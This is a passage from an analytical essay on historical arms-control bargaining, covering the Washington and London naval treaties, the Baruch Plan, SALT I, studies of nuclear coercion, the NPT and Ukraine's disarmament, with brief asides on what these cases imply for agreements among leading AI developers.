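Harding's public offer strengthened the American threat to build. According to Goldstein and Maurer, he wanted a proposal so obviously sincere that Congress would support the building programme if another power refused. Lodge didn't expect Britain or Japan to accept. A refusal might therefore have led Congress to provide the money needed to carry out the threat, though nobody can know whether it would have.

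On 1 December, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, the head of the Japanese delegation, warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, a naval race could leave Japan below 60% of American strength, the ratio it was resisting. The National WWII Museum notes in *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* that he also recognised that a treaty would shrink the American fleet.

### What the cables revealed

Japan's naval planners wanted 70%. The difference between that and 60% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. On 28 November, an American codebreaking office known as the Black Chamber intercepted Tokyo's instructions to its delegation, which listed four positions in order of preference:

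1. A ratio of 70%.
2. A ratio of 65%.
3. A ratio of 60%, if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific fortifications.
4. Hughes's original 60%, which the delegation was to avoid if possible.

The powers ended up very close to the third position. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) credits the decrypts with helping American negotiators get Japan to accept its minimum, although some decrypts arrived after the press had reported the news.

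Markle thinks the cables mostly confirmed a plan Hughes already had. More than two weeks before this cable, Hughes had proposed 60%, and he never moved from it. Separately, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the Japanese government wanted an agreement and was unlikely to support Kato in an extreme position. Kato had told reporters on 17 November that Japan should have slightly more than 60%. The cables probably made it less risky for Hughes to hold firm, but he had other reasons to do so.

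Hughes also did not use what he knew to force Japan down to its fourth position. He granted the concessions in its third position. The United States gave up little by doing so, and the concessions made the ratio easier for Kato to defend at home.

### Bases, the *Mutsu* and the other navies

The ban on new fortifications came out of a conversation on 1 December between Kato and Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation. Kato said that rumours of heavy American spending on bases in the Philippines and Guam made it hard for Japan to accept a smaller fleet. Balfour asked whether an understanding about bases would help, and then took the idea to Hughes.

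The treaty froze fortifications and naval bases on most of the three powers' Pacific islands (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without a strong base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting near Japan, so the ban gave Japan naval dominance in the region. The Americans gave up only bases that Congress was unlikely to fund, so the concession helped Japan far more than it hurt the United States.

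Vague wording nearly undid this bargain. A joint statement of 15 December exempted "the islands composing Japan proper" without listing them. In January, Japan claimed that they included Amami-Oshima and the Bonin Islands, but the British and Americans disagreed. Kato advised Tokyo to give way, warning that without an agreement on bases, the agreement on the ratio might also collapse. The treaty names Amami-Oshima and the Bonin Islands among the places that Japan could not fortify further.

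The *Mutsu* was harder to trade because it upset the ratio. Public donations had helped pay for it, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), and Japan had hurried to finish it before the conference could stop it. American experts said it was still incomplete. Japan was eventually allowed to keep it and scrapped the older *Settsu* instead. To compensate for this exception, the United States completed two more battleships and scrapped two old ones, while Britain could build two in exchange for scrapping four.

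France had less to bargain with because it had no large building programme to give up. It demanded as much tonnage as Japan and more than Italy, but the three leading navies could probably have signed without France, which could hardly afford to build enough to upset their ratio. France accepted equality with Italy in capital ships but successfully refused limits on cruisers and submarines.

### Why the limits held for battleships

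The treaty named every capital ship that each power could keep. A power building a replacement had to tell the others when it began construction and give the ship's size and main dimensions. The treaty provided no inspectors, but a battleship under construction is hard to hide. Work on a replacement could start three years before the old ship reached retirement age, which suggests that construction took about that long. Rivals would therefore have had time to respond before an illegal ship was ready to fight.

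Scrapping was also hard to reverse. Each power had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the first group of ships unfit for war, and another year to finish disposing of them. The five governments agreed not to transfer warships to other navies or build warships for countries outside the treaty that exceeded its size limits.

Any of the five powers could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, but the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936.

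Even so, fleets of equal tonnage could differ in strength. The treaty allowed each navy to add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship for protection against air and submarine attack. The United States and Japan modernised their battleships substantially, while Britain did not. British officials complained that the Americans were breaking the rules, and by the early 1930s many American officers believed their battle fleet was the stronger one.

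### Cruisers and the failure at Geneva

Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 60% of those amounts. The treaty dropped these totals. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build.

This encouraged navies to build large cruisers. Japan and France also used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets. But Goldstein and Maurer judged that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

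Britain, the United States and Japan tried to agree on limits for their cruiser fleets at Geneva in 1927. Britain and the United States had accepted equal battle fleets, but they had different uses for cruisers. Britain wanted about 70, many of them small, to protect trade routes across its empire. The United States had fewer overseas bases and preferred large cruisers with a longer range.

No single tonnage limit suited both the United States and Britain. With 300,000 tons, for example, the United States could have built 30 of the largest cruisers. Britain wanted enough ships for its empire, but to have 70 within the same limit, it would have had to keep their average size below 4,300 tons. Hughes's method of freezing existing strength would not have helped, because the Americans wanted equality and Britain had many more cruisers. The conference ended without an agreement.

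### What London added in 1930

President Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, pushed their governments to compromise at London in 1930. The new treaty divided cruisers by gun size, which allowed the United States more large cruisers and Britain more small ones.

| Tonnage limit | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
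| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Britain's total cruiser limit was only 5% higher than the American one. Japan got 60% of the American limit for large cruisers, 70% for smaller ones, and an equal limit for submarines. Its prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, had to overrule the navy's general staff to accept these terms. The treaty also barred its members from starting replacement battleships until the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

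France and Italy could not settle their own rivalry and stayed out of the cruiser limits. To deal with the danger this created, Article 21, often called the escalator clause, let a member exceed its own limits if it thought an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security. It first had to tell the other members by how much and why, and they could then build more in proportion. An outsider could therefore loosen the limits without destroying the agreement. But each member judged for itself whether it was threatened, so the clause could also have served as an excuse to build.

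### Japan's demand for equality

In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. At another conference in London a year later, it demanded the same overall limit as Britain and the United States, and it walked out in January 1936 when they refused. The Washington and London limits expired at the end of that year.

With a fleet equal to the American and British fleets, Japan could have controlled the western Pacific with little to fear from either country. Both had to defend several oceans, and the fortifications ban had kept them from building up bases near Japan.

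Japan asked for new terms while its economy was still far smaller than America's, whereas the follower in the earlier two-developer example asked because it had caught up. Goldstein and Maurer point to changes in Japan's politics and aims. The Depression and the conflict with China, where Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, had weakened the politicians who favoured cooperation. The government now wanted to expand, and a ratio based on the fleets of 1921 could not satisfy it.

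The American threat to outbuild Japan had probably also lost force. According to Markle, Hughes had insisted that the United States must build up to its treaty limits, and he blamed the trouble at later conferences on its failure to do so. A country that does not build the ships it is allowed will find it harder to convince others that it would win an arms race.

Japan could also leave without returning what it had received. It had enjoyed more than a decade without new American fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, and bases take years to build. In 1936, officials at the U.S. State Department were discussing whether Japan had asked again about renewing the fortifications article. Renewing that article alone would have kept the ban on new American fortifications in place after Japan had abandoned the ratio it accepted in return.

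### Would budgets have stopped the race anyway?

Historians disagree about how much the Washington treaty achieved. In *Calculated Risks*, Bruce Berkowitz argues that it may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have prevented heavy spending on battleships even without it. The senators' warning about Congress and the British government's wish to cut spending support his argument.

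Maurer replies, in his own chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, that the outcome was far from certain. Britain and the United States had failed to agree on naval limits in 1919. Before the conference, Britain's top admiral expected the Americans to insist on finishing the ships they had started, and the British government was resigned to building at least eight of its own. Maurer thinks an agreement to manage a build-up was more likely than deep cuts. After another year of construction, five more American battleships and two battle cruisers would probably have been over half finished, and harder to give up.

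Maurer is more convincing than Berkowitz on the size of the cuts. Britain had already tried stopping on its own, and the American programme had continued. Tight budgets would probably have slowed all three navies eventually, but each government would have had to cut without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. Berkowitz's case is stronger for the later 1920s, because no one can say how many of the planned ships Congress or the Japanese parliament would have funded.

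Some critics argue that the treaty harmed countries that signed it. Corelli Barnett calls the conference a catastrophe for Britain. He thinks Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan and built more ships. Other critics say the limits made Britain and the United States too slow to rearm in the 1930s. But the treaty's limits did not bind them after 1936, so their governments share the blame for that delay.

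### Counting ships and counting capabilities

A fixed ratio would be harder to apply to AI companies. Naval officers could count and measure ships. AI capability scores are much less precise and leave out models that companies keep private. Computing power is easier to count, at least in large data centres. But if companies limited only the computing power used for training, they could still compete through better algorithms or by giving finished models more time to work on each problem. The naval powers similarly turned to cruisers and modernised their old battleships.

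A ratio would also go out of date sooner, because a leading AI model is usually overtaken within a couple of months, whereas a battleship served for 20 years. A company that deleted a model would still know how to train another. And if companies fixed their relative sizes, as the navies did, they would be much more vulnerable to accusations of running a cartel than if they agreed on equal testing requirements.

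Unlike the five navies, the three leading AI developers have close competitors outside their group, so they would need something like the escalator clause from the start. It would have to specify how far an outsider must progress before members may speed up, and how much faster they may then go. Otherwise, any member that wanted to race could cite a new model from a company such as Moonshot as a reason to do so.

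Companies could more easily copy Hughes and Kato's trade of bases for battleships. But a company that gave a rival computing power in exchange for a longer delay would do better to provide it month by month, because a rival that received it all at the start might later leave the pact, as Japan did.

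## Nuclear weapons: from American monopoly to Soviet parity

All five naval powers at Washington had ships to give up, but when the United Nations took up atomic weapons in June 1946, only the United States had any. The Soviet Union was working hard to build its own, and the two governments failed to agree on how to control the bomb. In 1972, when their missile forces were roughly comparable, they signed two agreements limiting those forces. The same two governments therefore bargained both when the American lead was large and when it had almost disappeared, although much else changed in the 26 years between.

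### Baruch's offer and Gromyko's reply

The American proposal grew out of a government report named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*, the report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the technology and promote its peaceful use, but did not propose outlawing nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a stricter version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He asked for "condign punishments" for states that broke the rules and proposed that no great power be able to use its veto to escape them. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

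According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have given up its bombs in stages, taking each step only after the matching stage of international control was in place. On 19 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come before international control.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | All countries open their atomic work to international control | All countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months |
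| Later steps | The United States gives up its bombs in stages | Governments negotiate controls |
| Enforcement | International punishment, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the plan provided for decisions by majority vote and that the United States could count on a majority. Neither side changed its position. In late December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, so it went no further.

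### Who would disarm first

The talks could fail even if both governments preferred a ban to an arms race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they divide something worth 100 a year for 20 years. While the United States alone has the bomb, it gets 80 and the Soviet Union gets 20. The Soviet Union needs four years to build a bomb, and after that they get 50 each. The United States then averages 56 a year and the Soviet Union 44. If their arsenals cost each of them 5 a year, their disagreement payoffs are 51 and 39. A ban would save the 10 they spend on arms, and Nash's formula would give them 56 and 44.

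Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If the United States then refused to give them up, the Soviet Union would be left with 20, so it should accept only if it is at least 79% sure that the Americans will complete the last stage. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. If the Soviet Union then built a bomb in secret, the United States would be left with 20, so it should accept only if it is at least 86% sure of Soviet honesty. Both plans had the commitment problem that Fearon describes, and neither government trusted the other nearly enough to accept either plan on these terms.

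Baruch's stages resemble Schelling's advice to break a large exchange into small ones, but an exchange over the bomb was hard to divide. Even a few bombs could matter enormously, so the last stage carried most of the risk. The early Soviet steps were difficult to undo, because a government cannot hide its uranium plants again after inspectors have mapped them. American scientists, however, would still know how to build a bomb after the United States had destroyed its existing ones.

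The United States implied that it would keep its monopoly and go on building bombs if the Soviet Union refused. It did not threaten to attack. The Soviet Union complained that it could not negotiate fairly while the Americans could use the bomb to coerce others. But threatening to stay ahead gave the United States little bargaining power, because it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and would soon lose its monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

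The Americans may also have overestimated how long they would stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as much as 20 years to build a bomb. In the example, a United States that expects to keep its monopoly for 20 years wants at least 75 from an agreement, and a Soviet Union that expects to need four years wants at least 39. These demands add up to 114, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

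Some historians doubt that a better guarantee would have helped. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Baruch kept the veto clause although it gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. If neither government wanted a deal, no agreement would have left both better off, and more credible promises would not have changed that.

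The six months of talks fit either explanation. Neither side tested the other by offering, say, a few bombs in exchange for the first inspections. The commitment problem explains why neither side could accept the other's plan, but it doesn't settle whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that ended his own programme.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments so often refuse better inspection, even though it could reduce distrust. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no inspection can do both.

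In their model, state B can try to build a new weapon and state A can respond with war or an arms race. Let *S* be what both gain together from an agreement, *k* the cost of one attempt to build the weapon, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *G* how much better off B would be with the weapon than after being caught and punished. If A detects a failed attempt with probability τ, and the future counts at a rate δ, B keeps its promise when A can make the deal generous enough that

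δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward that B risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose the two states divide one unit per period with δ = 0.95, which makes the whole future worth 20. In an arms race, A gets 11 and B gets 7, so an agreement adds 2 to their total. Each attempt lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success, and a success raises B's payoff from 7 to 14. A must have at least a 22% chance of catching a failed attempt. If A's spies and satellites can achieve that alone, the two states need no inspectors.

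If they do need inspectors, the second condition matters. The inspectors' findings improve A's prospects in a conflict, and A may prefer to use them rather than keep the agreement. With these numbers, A's payoff from conflict can rise from 11 to about 12.4 before the deal collapses. If inspections good enough to catch B would raise it to 13, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

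Their clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

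Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between proof and safety. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into the palaces, and the United States invaded four months later anyway. If the United States mainly wanted to remove Saddam, better proof would not have satisfied it.

The same problem helps explain why the naval powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could count battleships in a dockyard. Inspectors would have had to examine stores and reserves to check an army, and visit factories that also made civilian planes to check an air force. France insisted on inspections of German forces. Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed how low its own stocks of war material had fallen, which could have led France to doubt British promises of help.

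In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles and limited what inspectors could see when verifying the ban. These missiles were hard to track by satellite because their launchers were mobile. The Americans at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer sites. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

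AI developers face a similar difficulty, since an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is not training a forbidden model may also see its methods, plans and security weaknesses. As with the missile sensor, inspections could measure only what the agreement limits, such as total computing power. Coe and Vaynman think that an outside inspector who reports nothing except whether each side is complying can also ease the problem, but only if both sides trust the inspector to be impartial and discreet.

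### What each side kept in 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of negotiations known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
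|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, without giving up older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could move some of its total to sea by retiring older launchers, up to 710 on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones. The Soviet Union kept 38% more launchers in all. But the agreement did not count heavy bombers or warheads, and the United States had about three times as many bombers and more than twice as many warheads. Neither side could say it was clearly ahead, and the talks never produced a common scale for comparing bombers with missiles.

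This made the terms hard to defend at home. The US Congress responded with a resolution asking that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The next agreement, signed in 1979, gave both sides the same total, which is easy to explain to a legislature even when the two sides' forces differ.

Parity also made small violations less important. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less under the limit. Ten secret bombs would have outnumbered the American stock in 1946, whereas 50 secret missiles would have added about 2% to the Soviet total in 1972.

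### Missile defences as bargaining chips

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. A defence of that size could not stop a full attack by a thousand or more missiles, so the treaty left both countries open to retaliation. A larger defence might have stopped the few missiles the other country had left after a surprise attack, and a country that feared this would have had reason to build more missiles or fire early.

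The Soviet Union had not always wanted such limits. In 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defences saved lives and that offensive weapons were the problem. By 1970, with the United States building a defence called Safeguard, Soviet negotiators preferred a treaty limiting only defences. The United States refused to limit Safeguard unless the Soviet Union also stopped adding missiles, and in May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate both limits together.

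Safeguard worked as a bargaining chip because it threatened to cost the Soviet Union more than it cost the United States. But the threat was less certain than it looked to Moscow. In August 1969, a Senate amendment to stop the programme failed on a tied vote. As with the Pacific bases in 1921, the United States traded away something Congress might not have funded for long. The country completed one Safeguard site in 1975 and closed it the following year.

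A bargaining chip of this kind has to be real enough to worry the other side, so a government must spend money on it, and that creates supporters who may not want to give it up. The United States avoided this problem with the freeze on launchers because it had no plans to build more, while the Soviet Union was adding large numbers every year. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) presents the Nixon administration's negotiation of the ABM Treaty as an attempt to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. Officials with different aims could therefore support the same treaty.

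### The warheads the agreement left out

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried. In 1970, the United States had begun to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any when the agreement was signed.

In April 1970 both sides proposed to ban MIRVs, each on terms the other could not accept. The American ban covered testing and deployment and required on-site inspections. It would have kept the Soviet Union from acquiring a technology that the Americans had already tested. The Soviet ban covered production and deployment but allowed testing, and it did not provide for inspectors. It would have let the Soviet Union catch up, and the Americans could not have checked whether it was making the warheads.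 The two countries were near parity in missiles but not in MIRVs, and the United States did not want to give up its lead.

That advantage lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and soon put them on missiles that were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. Between 1970 and 1980, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

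Putting multiple warheads on each missile made equal forces more dangerous because it gave each side a strong reason to fire first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy 500 of the enemy's missiles, and the other 500 could strike back. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and have 800 left.

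If AI companies limited training but not the computing power used to run finished models, the developer with the most of that computing power would likewise be the least willing to extend the limits to it.

### How far parity explains the agreement

The Soviet Union had turned down a similar freeze in 1964, when the United States had about four times as many land-based intercontinental missiles and a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By the time the SALT talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many of these missiles as the United States, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind.

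Coe and Vaynman give a different reason for the change. In 1964, neither side could verify a freeze without on-site inspections, which both disliked. By 1972, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite well enough to do without inspectors. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960, four years before the freeze proposal, but by 1972 the pictures showed more and governments trusted them more.

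A comparison with other talks between the two countries helps to separate parity from monitoring.

| Talks | Balance at the time | Monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Needed inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused | No agreement |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Large American lead | Each side could detect the banned tests from outside | Treaty |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Large American lead | Needed inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused | No agreement |
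| SALT I, 1969–72 | Rough parity | Satellites were enough | Treaty and five-year freeze |
| INF, 1980–83 | Parity overall, Soviet lead in these missiles | Needed inspections that both found too revealing | No agreement |
| INF, 1985–87 | Parity overall, American missiles in place from late 1983 | Both accepted limited inspections | Treaty |

In each case, the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement once there was a form of monitoring that both accepted. Parity was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the most useful case because the two countries reached it while the United States was far ahead. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not agree on inspections.

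Six cases are too few to settle the matter, and in two of them the military balance and the monitoring changed together. The American missiles that arrived in Europe from 1983 gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain that was separate from the new inspection rules. A test ban also does not lock in each side's relative strength as a freeze on missiles does. Parity probably mattered most in the Soviet decision to accept a ceiling on its forces, while satellites probably mattered most in both sides' decision to do without inspectors.

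Cost and politics also favoured arms control. Congress was tired of military spending during the Vietnam War, and a race in missile defences would have been expensive for both countries. The Soviet Union had clashed with China on their border in 1969, and Nixon visited Beijing three months before he went to Moscow. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for a stable nuclear balance does not fully explain the negotiations. In his view, the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, challenges that both feared might increase the chance of war between them.

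### Does nuclear superiority make threats work?

If a larger arsenal makes threats more effective, the United States lost a bargaining tool when the Soviet Union caught up. Political scientists disagree about whether a larger arsenal has this effect. In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies with opposite conclusions.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) starts from brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. A state that stands to gain *V* and would lose *C* in a war should accept a risk of up to *V*/(*V* + *C*). If *V* is 10 and *C* is 90, the limit is 10%. A state with a larger arsenal may expect less damage, because it can destroy more of the enemy's weapons. If this lowers its *C* to 60, its limit rises to 14%, so its opponent should back down first. Kroenig tested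 this on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later work, reports that states with the larger arsenal were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals than those with the smaller one.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, find no such advantage. They studied threats meant to make another country change its behaviour or give something up, rather than threats meant to deter an attack. They expect the targets of such threats not to believe them, because nuclear weapons destroy territory rather than capture it, and a state that used them over a limited dispute would face a severe diplomatic backlash.

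*Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, describes data on 210 demands backed by a threat of force between 1918 and 2001. Some demands involved several countries, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counts as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
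|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, after adjusting for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

Once the figures are adjusted for conventional military power, past conflict, the stakes and shows of force, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is no longer statistically significant. The data therefore do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they also provide no evidence that the weapons help. The results were similar when Sechser and Fuhrmann counted warheads instead of recording only whether a state had any, and when they allowed successful threats to involve fighting that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

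They also looked for brinkmanship directly. Nuclear-armed challengers mobilised troops or made other shows of force in 78% of cases, and non-nuclear challengers did so in 74%. Leaders with nuclear weapons therefore do not seem to push harder than other leaders, though Kroenig's argument requires that they do.

### Why the two studies differ

Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compare nuclear states with non-nuclear states, so both findings could be true. A large arsenal might help in a grave crisis between two nuclear powers but be useless for making Iran release hostages.

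They also count different events. Sechser and Fuhrmann criticise the database of international crises behind Kroenig's study because about 85% of its crises contain no coercive threat. For example, it lists a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets and they had conceded nothing. Studies of this kind also often count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for coercion, even though the war happened because Iraq had rejected the demand to leave Kuwait.

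These are serious faults in data meant to measure whether threats work. But a strict definition of success also has drawbacks. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States, which had a far larger arsenal, got the Soviet Union to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, but also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A study that records only the withdrawal will attribute to the threat alone a result that American concessions helped to secure.

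Neither study has many cases that resemble a confrontation between equals. Only 49 of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 242 challengers had nuclear weapons, and ten of those succeeded. Even if the cases were independent, a 20% success rate among 49 challengers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 34%. Only four of the failed nuclear threats they list had a nuclear-armed target: three Soviet demands on China, and India's 2001 demand that Pakistan suppress terrorist groups.

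Governments also choose when to make threats, which can bias the data. If a nuclear state usually gets its way without making a threat, those successes are never recorded, and only the difficult disputes remain. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that nuclear states' demands were less often over high stakes. About 51% concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for non-nuclear challengers. They also got much the same result from a statistical model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works.

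Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are not convinced that this solves the problem. States enter and leave crises according to their interests and strength, so those that remain as a crisis escalates are likely to be similarly determined and capable. Comparing only these states may hide the effects that nuclear weapons had earlier. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, focus on whether enough of an arsenal would survive an attack rather than on its size. On that view, a smaller power can resist threats long before it reaches parity.

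*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the studies disagree because nuclear crises work in different ways, so the results depend on the cases and methods researchers choose. That seems right. Sechser and Fuhrmann have the stronger case on explicit demands, since their data at least contain such demands. The effect of a larger arsenal remains uncertain when two nuclear powers are in a crisis that neither wants to lose.

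### Two near-equals and the countries behind them

Four years before SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In August 1967, they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty recognised only five countries as nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they could share in civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

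"Collusion", the word Coe and Vaynman used in the title of their 2015 article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, is a good description of how two rivals can treat everyone else. Either superpower alone would have had trouble denying the bomb to its allies, because a rejected ally could have turned to the other for help. That option disappeared when both refused.

The arrangement was weakest where there was a third supplier. China did not join the treaty until 1992 and helped Pakistan with its weapons programme. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over that programme in 1979, but resumed it in 1981 to get Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan therefore had good reason to doubt that American sanctions would last.

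Sanctions appear to have a poor record overall, but Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that their successes are hard to see. After American laws of the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, governments that depended on American trade or protection mostly did not start weapons programmes. Those that did had little to lose, so the sanctions that the United States imposed usually failed. Miller supports this with statistics on nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000 and with the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which both stopped under American pressure.

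Civil nuclear help was a riskier incentive, because it also taught the recipient skills it would need to break its promise. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. Leading AI developers would run a similar risk if they offered smaller companies access to their best models in return for not training their own, because a company can use a strong model's answers to train another model.

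### Ukraine and the price of a promise

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine. Washington and Moscow both wanted them moved to Russia. In January 1994, the three governments agreed that Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and that Russia would deliver 100 tonnes of reactor fuel over the same period. The United States also promised money for dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine transferred its last warheads in 1996.

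The exchange of fuel for warheads was gradual, as Schelling recommends, so either side could have stopped if the other did. The security promise, however, mattered only in the future, when Ukraine would have nothing left to withhold. The memorandum required its signatories to consult each other in a dispute but did not oblige the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

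Ukraine might not have been able to keep a working deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed money and several years to gain control of the weapons and maintain them. It would also have faced pressure from both the United States and Russia while its economy was collapsing. Its disagreement payoff was therefore low, which helps explain why it accepted such a weak guarantee. But a government considering a similar bargain today will know that Russia later violated that guarantee by invading Ukraine.

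Other cases have made such promises even less credible. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, but in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad under a 2015 agreement that lifted sanctions, but the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions in 2018. Iran had kept the ability to enrich uranium and used it to rebuild its stock. Ukraine could not get its warheads back, although it had been able to use the reactor fuel it received in exchange for them.

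## Two technology races: the human genome and the video disc

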